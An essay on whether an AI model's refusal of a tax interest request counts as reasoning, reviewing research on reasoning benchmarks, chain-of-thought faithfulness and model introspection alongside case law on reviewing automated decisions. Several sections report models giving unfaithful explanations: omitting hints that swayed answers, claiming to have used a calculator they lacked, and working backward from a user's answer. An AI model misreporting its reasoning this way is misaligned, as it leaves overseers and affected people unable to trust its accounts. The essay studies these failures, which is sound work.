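The best-known argument that language models lack general methods is based on their failures. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They used puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 and ten need 1,023.

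The models' accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. The models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size. Giving them the solution procedure hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. The researchers suggested that the river puzzle was rarer in its training data, which would point to recall.

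Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the longest solutions ran into limits on output length and that some of the river puzzles had no solution. He later said he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but he was right about the river puzzles. Six or more pairs of travellers cannot all cross in a boat for three, and Apple's researchers had counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated some of the tests, using only solvable river puzzles. Models solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, and output length did not fully explain this.

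The dispute showed that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures, but not that they lacked a procedure. Most people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would still make a mistake if they wrote out 1,023 moves by hand. Reid's case needs only one comparison between two periods, so a failure on long puzzles is weak evidence about it.

### Problems with no published answer

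By late 2026, models could solve problems whose answers they could not look up. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, most of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run as an agent that could search the web and run programs, got 49 of the final answers right, and 46 without web search.

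Some of the physicists had used AI tools on their own solutions, so the researchers cannot rule out that answers leaked into the training data. However, the researchers first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the physicists' solutions. A model repeating a leaked solution would have repeated its error.

Many of the problems are altered versions of published ones, which makes them good tests for shortcuts. One is based on a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions but requires the result in four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 recalled the five-dimensional formulas and used them without adapting them, although they do not hold in four dimensions.

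Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s and concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Efficient methods for calculating the determinant have long existed, and the proofs show that the permanent can't be calculated with only a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check line by line.

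The models could not have recalled an answer, because nobody had one. They did recall known techniques, as mathematicians do. A correct proof does not show how it was found, since an agent could generate candidate arguments and keep those that pass a check. But there are far too many possible arguments for blind trial and error to have found a proof. These results count against the view that language models only retrieve and recombine stored answers, though they do not settle whether the process was mental.

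### From what a model can do to what it did

The ATO might argue that a model capable of physics research can surely compare three weeks with five months, and that it is perverse to doubt that it did so for Reid. Similarly, a court will usually assume that a competent officer who signs a refusal thought about it. The research on arithmetic gives the argument some support, because the models reused the same parts in very different settings. A model with a general way of comparing periods of time may well use it on tax letters.

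But the ability to reason doesn't show that reasoning took place, which is what a court needs to know. Ian Celantano was capable of reasoning about interest, yet the Federal Court found that he had not done so before the letter went out. ATO staff handled phone requests without considering the cause of the delay, and nobody suggested that they were incapable of considering it.

A strong model can also rely on recall for an individual problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 physics problems with web access. On one that it failed, it used the starting data from a published paper instead of the data specified in the question. It did not make that mistake when Chandra and colleagues ran it without web access.

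The conditions differ too. Astra wrote an average of about 18,000 tokens per physics problem and could run programs, whereas the ATO's model output one word. Any comparison between Reid's illness and her delay had to take place within a single pass through the network. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition shows that a single pass can include more than one step, but addition is much simpler than a day's work in physics.

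Researchers choose unpublished problems because a model cannot recall the answers. Reid's letter, by contrast, is a kind of request the ATO receives in bulk, so a model trained on past decisions could easily have learned a shortcut for it. Success on hard, new problems is therefore weakest as evidence of how a model handles the routine letters that agencies most want to automate.

A model that usually reasons may still reach most of its refusals without reasoning. Suppose it properly compares illness and delay in 60 of every 100 letters and refuses 18 of those taxpayers. It handles the other 40 letters by a shortcut that always produces a refusal. Most taxpayers get a proper comparison, but only 18 of the 58 refusals, or 31 per cent, result from one.

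The engineers would do better to test the model on variations of Reid's letter. They could write a few hundred versions with different delays and hospital stays, and check whether the difference between the two periods determines when the model switches between "refuse" and "cancel". If it does, they could look for the part of the network that compares the periods, disable it, much as Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, and run her actual letter again. If the model were just as likely to refuse her, a shortcut would have been enough to produce her refusal, however well the model compares periods in other letters.

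## Evidence from the model's own account of its reasoning

The engineers could also ask the model why it refused Dana Reid. Suppose they show it her letter and its output, and it gives a sensible explanation that three weeks in hospital cannot account for a five-month delay and nothing else in the letter explains the rest. If an officer had written that in a file note at the time, the ATO would have had good evidence of a mental process.

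The paragraph's value as evidence depends on when the model wrote it and what it describes. A chain of thought comes before the answer and may have helped produce it, whereas an explanation written afterwards cannot have. A model can also report on its internal states, for example by answering whether it is "thinking about" hospitals. The paragraph about Reid is an explanation written after the answer. The refusal itself has no chain of thought, because the model output a single word. If the engineers ran her letter again and told the model to reason first, they would be studying a different process, which might give a different result.

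### Why written steps can matter

A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it produces a word. But each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so once it has written "129 days remain unexplained", it can use that result without calculating it again. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that helps a model with long or complicated tasks.

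The answer may still not depend on the reasoning written before it. The model could reach the answer "refuse" while processing the letter and then write the reasons that usually accompany a refusal. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, trained probes on activations from just before the written reasoning starts. They found that models trained to follow instructions have often determined their answer by that point. Such an answer could still come from reasoning inside the network, but not from the written steps.

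Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes between text that is sufficient for an answer, meaning that it determines the answer, and text that is necessary, meaning that changing it changes the answer. A chain of thought that ends with "so the request fails" might be sufficient for "refuse" even if the model would have refused without writing anything.

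### Cutting and corrupting the steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's written reasoning to test whether its answer depended on it. In one question, 30 per cent of the Huhulians, an invented people, own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2 per cent. The researchers then changed the second figure to 20 per cent in one sentence of the model's reasoning. Continuing from that sentence, the model calculated 6 per cent and chose 4.67 per cent from options that did not include 6, so its answer evidently depended on the written reasoning.

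Researchers cut models' chains of thought short and asked for an answer straight away. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, compared with more than 60 per cent on algebra problems. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of writing steps did not come just from having more time to compute. Rewording the steps made little difference, which counts against the idea that their wording carried hidden information. Larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks, possibly because they could answer more of the questions without writing out steps.

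In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer model, Gemma 2 9B. They took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue.

| Task | Usual accuracy | Wrong answers after a corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
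| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers corrupted numbers in the arithmetic and statements in the other tasks. But when they corrupted numbers in a harder arithmetic task, the model went wrong 64.5 per cent of the time, so difficulty does seem to be what matters.

When the model still got the right answer, it had either ignored the error or corrected it. A correction such as "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" would be some evidence of the readiness for correction that Broome associates with reasoning, but these corrections are hard to count. Jia and Mu used another language model to sort the responses, and the share it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4 to 89 per cent depending on its instructions. People who checked a sample thought many of the supposed corrections were cases of ignoring the error.

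Comparing three weeks with five months is easy for a current model, so its answer to a letter like Reid's may depend very little on any steps it writes. The engineers could test this without an interpretability tool by having the model reason about her letter, changing "129 days" to "10 days" in its written reasoning, and letting it continue. If it then cancelled the interest, they would know that it had used the written figure. If it still refused, it might have ignored the figure or checked it against the letter.

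### Hints that go unmentioned

A chain of thought can also omit something that changed the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that these cues influenced the models' answers but did not appear in the written reasoning.

Anthropic's "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025) tested models trained to reason at length. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and, whenever a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a court should not give reasoning more weight because it is long.

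Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions and six types of hint. In 41,832 runs, hints changed the answer 10,276 times. Individual models acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time, and this rate depended more on model family and training method than on size. When the hint was an invitation to agree with somebody, models acknowledged it only 53.9 per cent of the time. The exact figures are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

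Young also found keywords acknowledging a hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6 per cent of their final answers. If the ATO kept the model's letters but discarded its reasoning, it could lose the only written trace of an improper influence.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. No short text can include everything a network computes. In their experiments on Llama 3 and Gemma 3, many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, including more than half of them for some models. Even *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), which is much more critical, asks for a simplified but accurate model of what caused the answer, not an account of every internal computation.

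The objection is fair, but it does not excuse every omission. Suppose an officer's notes discuss Reid's illness at length, but he refused her because a colleague told him to. Everything in the notes might be accurate, and they could still mislead a court about why he refused. The engineers could test the model for this kind of omission by adding a sentence to a borderline version of Reid's letter, such as "the officer on the phone said you would probably refuse". If the sentence changed the output, they could check whether the model's stated reasoning mentioned it.

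Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that argue for "yes" to both of two contradictory questions. The engineers could ask in one run whether the ATO should cancel Reid's interest and in another whether it should refuse to cancel it. If the model argued for "yes" both times, the reasons it gave probably had little influence on its answers.

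### When a model needs the steps

Models can easily use hints without writing anything, so these results may look worse than they would for harder tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Emmons and colleagues in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. Dhoot repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them. When a hint required a calculation, they chose the hinted answer about as often as they would have without the hint. Presumably they could not do the calculation without writing it down, so they could not easily use the hint without revealing it.

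METR argues on similar grounds that a chain of thought may contain enough information for developers to monitor a model, even if it isn't complete. That is encouraging for the long physics calculations that GPT-6 Astra can do. It helps the ATO less, because a model can produce a routine letter without writing out its reasoning. The agency would have a better argument about a taxpayer with several illnesses and years of part payments, whose case the model could not resolve in a single pass.

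*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that tests of this kind can show that a model relies on its chain of thought, but cannot rule out that it also relies on something else. A model could need to write down Reid's dates to calculate the delay and still refuse her because of her occupation.

### When tracing contradicts the text

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare what Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote with what it computed. In one test, the model had to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, and the researchers concluded that the model was probably guessing. They could not be certain, because the graphs miss much of the model's computation.

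In a second version, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model then gave the cosine as 0.8, as though it had calculated the value. According to the graph, it had instead divided the user's 4 by the 5 from the next step. Suppressing the features for either number made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the model's written reasoning ended at the new number.

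In one of the three examples, the model's written reasoning was faithful. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it using the square root of 64, and it gave the right answer whatever the user suggested. The researchers chose all three examples with a good idea of what they would find, so the examples do not show how often models write unfaithful reasoning.

Dividing 4 by 5 is a good inference, but it finds the cosine that would make the user right instead of the actual cosine. The same could happen with Reid's letter if the model's instructions mentioned that the ATO refuses most requests from repeat late payers. The model might start from a refusal and work out which facts would support it. That could count as reasoning about how to support a refusal, but it would not satisfy Pintarich because it isn't reasoning about whether to refuse.

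An after-the-fact explanation can be wrong even when the model did the task correctly. When asked how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It did not mention the rough estimate of the sum that it had used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to explain addition by imitating explanations in their training data, but learn to add in a different way. The sensible paragraph about Reid's three weeks in hospital might likewise imitate what tax officers write, regardless of how the model used her letter.

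### Planting a concept and asking about it

A model's account of its reasoning would be more valuable if the model had some access to its own activations. Conversation alone cannot establish this, because a model could imitate the many descriptions of human thought in its training data. Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted known concepts into the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed. Anthropic first published these experiments in October 2025.

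To find the activation pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it detected anything. Because injecting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it, a trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. None of the commercial models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

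In one odd failure, the model denied detecting anything after Lindsey planted "ocean", then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable, and that models may invent other details of what they report. He counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes, is not inferred from the model's own earlier output, and draws on a representation of the state itself. He found only indirect evidence of such a representation.

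Another of his experiments is more relevant to explanations of past outputs. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response, then asked the model whether it had meant to write it. The model called the word an accident. But if the researchers had also added a representation of "bread" to the activations from before the word, the model said it was intentional. So a model's account of an earlier output can depend on the activations that preceded it, and a model can claim to have intended a word it did not choose.

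In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. When concepts were injected at the most effective layer, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 54 per cent of coherent responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 32 per cent. Neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. About three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect something unusual without being able to identify it.

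Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt even that the models detect changes to their activations specifically. They added trials in which they injected no concept and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with one. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models could not reliably distinguish altered prompts from altered activations. A general sensitivity to anything odd would explain this. Singh and colleagues add that a simple rule could accurately print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold, without examining any thoughts.

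They did not test Claude, and later work is somewhat more favourable to introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed a model's hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and found evidence that the changes caused the model's reports. But results vary greatly with the wording. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving a Llama model a document about introspection cut its accuracy at detecting planted concepts from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, although a similar document helped a Qwen model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, fairly describes the overall evidence as mixed.

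Detecting a planted word is also very different from identifying why one refused a request. Work by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues discuss, comes closer to testing the second ability. They trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors, and the models could then report those weights accurately. But a model may have learned general facts about how it chooses without observing any particular choice. The ATO's model could correctly report that it usually gives medical evidence little weight and still be wrong about its reasoning in Reid's case.

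The engineers could test her case more directly if they had found the part of the network that represents "129 days unexplained". They could change it, let the model answer, and then ask for its reasons. A faithful explanation should change along with the conclusion. If the model still gave the same paragraph about three weeks and five months, a court should give that paragraph no weight.

### How well people know their own reasons

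People are often wrong about their reasons too. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and most often preferred the pair on the far right. They said they had chosen on quality, and almost all denied that position had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by citing a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. Lederman and Mahowald see a resemblance to the models they studied, which detect that something is unusual and then make up what it was.

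A wrong explanation therefore does not show that a person or model failed to reason. Most people can add without being able to describe accurately how they do it, and Claude 3.5 Haiku got 95 by a method that arguably counts as reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who accept unconscious inference, would not expect reasoners to know how they reached their conclusions. Boghossian's account is stricter because it covers only reasoning that the reasoner can become aware of. If a model could never find out why it refused Reid, its refusal would not be reasoning in his sense, and neither would many quick human judgements.

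Courts can accept testimony from officers despite these findings without having to accept a model's explanation as well, though the ATO might argue otherwise. Nisbett and Wilson did not deny that people know what they were paying attention to or what they intended, and Celantano testified mainly about that kind of thing. He had to say only whether he had reached a conclusion about the interest, not what had caused it, and he had notes from the time to support him. The experiments on planted concepts suggest that some models may sometimes have a little knowledge of this kind, but nobody has shown that a model can reliably report whether it considered a question before it produced a one-word answer.

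## What a court could do with interpretability evidence

A court that gave no weight to the model's own explanation for refusing Dana Reid could still consider what the engineers had measured inside the network. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo argues that such measurements may eventually let courts check whether the stated reasons were the real ones, which they have never been able to do with officials.

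### Caputo's proposal

Caputo traces the problem to 1887, when Congress created the first modern federal regulator to oversee the railways. Judges could not assess technical decisions about freight rates, so they came to check the agency's procedure instead, including whether it had kept a record and acted on enough evidence. In Caputo's view, courts find out from such checks only what officials say they did. Experienced officials learn to produce paperwork that survives review, whatever they were thinking at the time.

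Caputo gives two examples of what investigators might find inside a neural network. One is a pattern of activation associated with deception or pretext. The other is activations indicating that a model was "actually reasoning about" an alternative proposed in a comment on a draft rule. If such findings became reliable, courts could review the substance of decisions again, and agencies could do less paperwork.

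The second example asks a lot of current methods, since features for the proposed alternative might be active simply because the comment mentions it.

Caputo calls this part of his proposal speculative. He accepts that current techniques give limited insight into large models, and notes a continuing debate about when interpretations of such models are meaningful. He expects judges to check that the agency carried out a suitable analysis and that technical experts reviewed it, much as judges already do with scientific evidence. He does not expect them to read activations.

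His more immediate proposals do not depend on interpretability. Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" that records each system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. An audit could help decide whether the ATO should use the model at all. It would help less with Reid's case, because a model that handles most letters properly could still have used a shortcut when it refused hers.

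### Justifications, causes and motives

Some legal scholars doubt that courts need to know what happened inside the model. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) examines the legal duty to explain decisions that officials make with a computer's help. *Thoughts on the Black Box* (Slosser, 2022) sets out the group's view that this duty has never required an account of what caused the decision. A caseworker has to state the legal basis for a refusal so that the applicant can challenge it, but nobody asks how his brain produced the refusal or which thought mattered most. The group thinks a machine should meet the same standard.

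On this view, a court would ask whether "three weeks in hospital cannot account for a five-month delay" is a good reason under section 8AAG, and the list of features would add very little. Slosser proposes a test in which a caseworker and a computer each draft a decision, and a senior official signs the more convincing draft without knowing which one wrote it. He limits this to routine written cases in which past decisions count for a lot. He also concedes that keeping the human standard could entrench the vague explanations agencies already give.

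Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, also argues that a short explanation in terms of beliefs and aims is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified. If a council banned tall buildings, for example, the public would learn more from a sentence about protecting local parks than from scans of the members' brains taken before the vote. But Zerilli adds that people must be able to use the explanation to predict what the system would do in other cases. If it predicts poorly, it has probably missed the factors that influenced the decision.

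His best example is a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. The explanation "It takes snow as a sign of a wolf" is short and predicts the network's mistakes. It also shows that the network's classifications are unjustified, because snow is not part of a wolf. By this standard, "no hardship shown" would be a useful explanation if it predicted which other letters the model refused. Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need more, for example when a system relies on a correlation that nobody understands. One system found that pneumonia patients with asthma recovered unusually well, probably because doctors treated them more aggressively, but not every odd correlation has a known explanation.

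Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, think courts want the reasons that moved the decision-maker, though they agree that courts do not want a causal account of anyone's brain. In their example, a lactose-intolerant woman refuses a piece of cake because she wrongly believes it contains milk. That belief is still her motivating reason. A description of her neurons would explain what caused the refusal but would not give her reason for it.

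Sarid and Ben-Zvi find the same interest in motives in Department of Commerce v New York (2019), a case about the US government's plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The Supreme Court looked for the reasons the Secretary of Commerce had acted on, not the best reasons anyone could give. It concluded that his stated reason, enforcing voting rights law, was contrived and sent the decision back.

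Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, reply that only the quality of the justification matters. They argue that a person's motives are a black box too, and may have nothing to do with what legally justifies the decision. If motives matter at all, they add, the relevant ones are the institution's, not those of any individual in it.

The reply works well for the ordinary duty to give reasons, which mainly lets people judge whether a decision is defensible. It does not account for the census case, where the government lost because its justification was not the real one. It also does not fit Pintarich, because a good justification written afterwards cannot supply a conclusion that nobody reached. Reid's complaint that nobody considered her illness raises the same problem.

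Sarid and Ben-Zvi's account leaves more room for evidence about features. A neuron's activation is no more a reason than a brain scan is, but a feature for a long hospital stay would concern a fact that counts in Reid's favour. They also do not extend their criticism to any model that can show how it reached its output, although they report doubts about whether such explanations match what the model computes. At best, the ATO's list would identify causes that may or may not be the model's reasons.

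A persuasive explanation can also do harm. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) point out that the duty to give reasons works largely by making human officials think harder before they decide. An explanation that engineers extract from a network afterwards cannot have that effect. They consider four purposes that reasons serve in law and find that explaining AI outputs to the people affected serves only one well, strengthening the decision-maker's authority. An explanation such as "No hardship shown" might persuade Reid to give up a good case.

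### A refused phone contract

European law already requires some explanations of automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient, and a second court asked the CJEU what the firm had to tell her.

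According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a firm that automates credit assessments must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. It might be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it.

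The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible justification unrelated to how the system worked. But the ruling does not require the system to have reasoned. Explaining how different data would have changed the result only identifies drivers, which a simple script could also have. If Reid lived in Vienna, the agency might have to tell her that the output would have been "cancel" if she had spent fourteen weeks in hospital. Its engineers could find that out by editing her letter and running the model again. The list of two features would probably help her no more than "equal weighting" helped the Austrian customer.

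Checking such an explanation takes more information than understanding it. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the customer to have the data about her, the formula, the value the firm gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could verify the explanation. A credit score's formula may be short enough to print. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to the list of scores would be its outputs on many similar letters.

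### An officer's working notes

A Canadian judge was much less interested in how a decision was made. The Federal Court of Canada's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024) concerns a refused study permit. The officer doubted that the applicant, a 38-year-old who ran a business in Iran, had good reason to study in Canada or would leave afterwards. The officer had used Chinook, a program that arranges application information in spreadsheets and offers ready-made reasons for refusal. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post on the case, doubts that Chinook counts as artificial intelligence.

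The applicants asked to see the working notes the officer had made in Chinook. Justice Battista accepted that such notes are evidence of an officer's thought process, but held that thoughts are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" when a court assesses reasons. He found the refusal unreasonable without the notes, solely because the officer's reasons did not fit the detailed evidence the applicants had given.

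If a human officer's notes are marginal in a case of this type, a model's activations presumably would be too. Battista did accept that evidence about the software could sometimes matter. He thought that risk warnings from a separate data-mining tool could raise concerns about bias if they entered Chinook, but the officer had received no such warning about these applicants. He also warned the government that routinely deleting material from Chinook could cause it trouble in a later case.

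In Pintarich, by contrast, Ian Celantano's notes were central. Battista had to decide whether an officer's written reasons were good enough, while the Australian judges had to decide whether an officer had reached any conclusion about the interest. Evidence of a thought process matters far more to the second question. If Reid were in Canada, she might do better to ignore the model's internals and argue that the agency's reasons did not address her three weeks in hospital.

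### Three versions of Reid's refusal

In Reid's case as it stands, no officer handled the request, and no statute makes the model's output a decision. Changing either fact changes what evidence about the model could establish:

| Version | What a court would examine | Could evidence about the model prove it? | Could it disprove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves the output unread | The officer's thinking | No | No |
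| An officer reviews the output | The officer's thinking | No | Only indirectly |
| A statute makes the output the decision | Whether the model did what the statute requires | Partly | Often |

**An officer approves the output unread.** Suppose an officer with authority over interest finds the model's output, "refuse", in a queue and clicks "approve" without opening Reid's letter. Under Pintarich, a court would look for the officer's own conclusion about her illness, and he has none. Proof that the model had reasoned well would not help the ATO, and Reid would not need to prove that it had used a shortcut. The duty in the Morgan cases would also fall on the officer.

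The useful evidence would be his testimony and the computer's record of when he opened the file. Australian courts already draw conclusions from timing. In Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection (2017), the Full Federal Court found that a minister had spent at most 43 minutes considering whether to cancel two men's visas. It held that this was too short for the active thought the law required, given how much material he had to consider.

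*How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier CJEU ruling on European data protection law, SCHUFA, about companies that "draw strongly" on a score when they decide whether to sign a contract. The score then counts as an automated decision, so a human signature at the end does not remove the customer's right to an explanation. Under Justice Kerr's dissenting approach in Pintarich, what drove the output could also bear on whether the refusal was lawful.

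**An officer reviews the output.** AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a tool meant to work this way for unemployment claims in Nevada. It drafts a recommendation from hearing transcripts and documents, and a human referee signs or revises it. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. If the ATO's officer reads Reid's letter, compares three weeks with five months and agrees with the model, the officer has gone through a mental process on the right question, even if the model had looked up its answer.

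Five minutes may be enough for a short letter, but people tend to defer to a computer's recommendation. Caputo suggests random audits and counting how often each official overrules the system. An official who never overrules it, or who approves cases faster than anyone could read them, is probably not reviewing them. For the most serious decisions, Caputo would have officials write their own reasons. A court would learn more about the official from these measures than from any study of the model.

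Evidence about the model could still matter indirectly. Suppose the officer read only the model's summary, and it left out the hospital stay. In Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend (1986), officials gave a minister a summary that omitted a company's submissions about the true location of a uranium deposit. The High Court held that the minister had failed to consider something he was bound to consider. Reid could make the same argument by comparing the summary with her letter, without anyone looking inside the network. If the engineers found that the model tended to recommend refusing plasterers, she could also argue that an irrelevant factor had affected the officer's decision through the model's recommendation, though she would have to show that he gave the recommendation some weight.

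If a statute made a program's output the decision, much would depend on the statute's wording. Under a scheme like the one for disability payments, the program's internal steps would hardly matter. But if Parliament let a language model apply the "fair and reasonable" test itself, and made its output the Commissioner's decision, a court might have to decide whether the model had taken account of what section 8AAG makes relevant, such as the cause of the delay.

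Interpretability evidence would be most useful in this version, because the model's own processing would be at issue and nobody would have to prove that the processing was mental. If the engineers showed that the model had computed the days Reid's illness left unexplained and used the result, the ATO would have good evidence that it had complied. Reid would have good evidence that the ATO had not complied if the model gave the same output for any length of hospital stay, on letters where nothing else could justify a refusal.

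### Putting an expert in the witness box

Either side would need an expert to present such evidence. In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires that side to show that its expert probably used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the facts. Since Daubert v Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), judges have considered whether a method is testable, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards govern its use, and how widely the field accepts it.

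Experiments that change a model's activations are testable, and researchers have published and criticised many of them. Their error rate would be a weak point, because the published rates come from other models and tasks, such as completing sentences about state capitals. Those rates do not measure how often an expert would be wrong to say that a model had reasoned about a tax letter. The engineers could estimate this by training some copies of the model to use a known shortcut and others to compare illness with delay, then asking investigators who had not been told which were which to identify each copy's method.

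Even fairly accurate results might not settle the case. Suppose that 18 of every 58 refusals by a model come from a real comparison and 40 from a shortcut. Suppose also that investigators recognise 80 per cent of the refusals that came from a comparison, but mistake 20 per cent of the shortcut refusals for reasoned ones. They would label about 14 of the first group and 8 of the second as reasoned, and the label would be correct about 64 per cent of the time. That is enough for the civil standard of proof, which is more likely than not. If they mistook 40 per cent of the shortcut refusals, the label would be correct only about 47 per cent of the time, and the same expert opinion would not meet the standard.

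Australian law instead allows an expert, under section 79 of the Evidence Act 1995, to give an opinion based wholly or substantially on specialised knowledge from training, study or experience. In R v Tang (2006), a New South Wales appeal court declined to add a separate test of reliability, but it still limited an anatomist's evidence. She could describe similarities between the accused and a robber in security footage, but her method did not support the further opinion that they were the same person. Similarly, a court in Reid's case could let an engineer testify that a feature had affected the output, but not that the model had considered Reid's request.

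**Access.** Reid's expert would need only permission to run the model to test edited letters. Probes and interventions require its weights or activations, which sellers of commercial models usually keep secret. Caputo proposes that courts use protective orders, under which only the court and, where appropriate, the challenger's experts see the confidential material. The CJEU requires a company that claims a trade secret to give the information to the court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. Reid would also have to find and pay an expert for a dispute over $800.

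An expert would need to test the exact version of the model that produced the refusal. Companies often update and withdraw models, and a different version may use a different method. The ATO would therefore need to keep a working copy of the model, the instructions it placed before Reid's letter, any other documents it supplied and the settings it used. A dossier that records only the version's name would not be enough.

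**Reproducibility.** Language models often choose each word at random according to the probabilities they compute, so the same letter could produce "refuse" on one run and "cancel" on the next. This is a smaller problem for a one-word output, because the random choice comes after the network has finished its computation. A second run on the same letter should involve the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. A model that writes a page of reasoning first is harder to study, because each randomly chosen word affects everything after it. The ATO would have to save the full text of that reasoning and feed it back to the model to recover the original activations.

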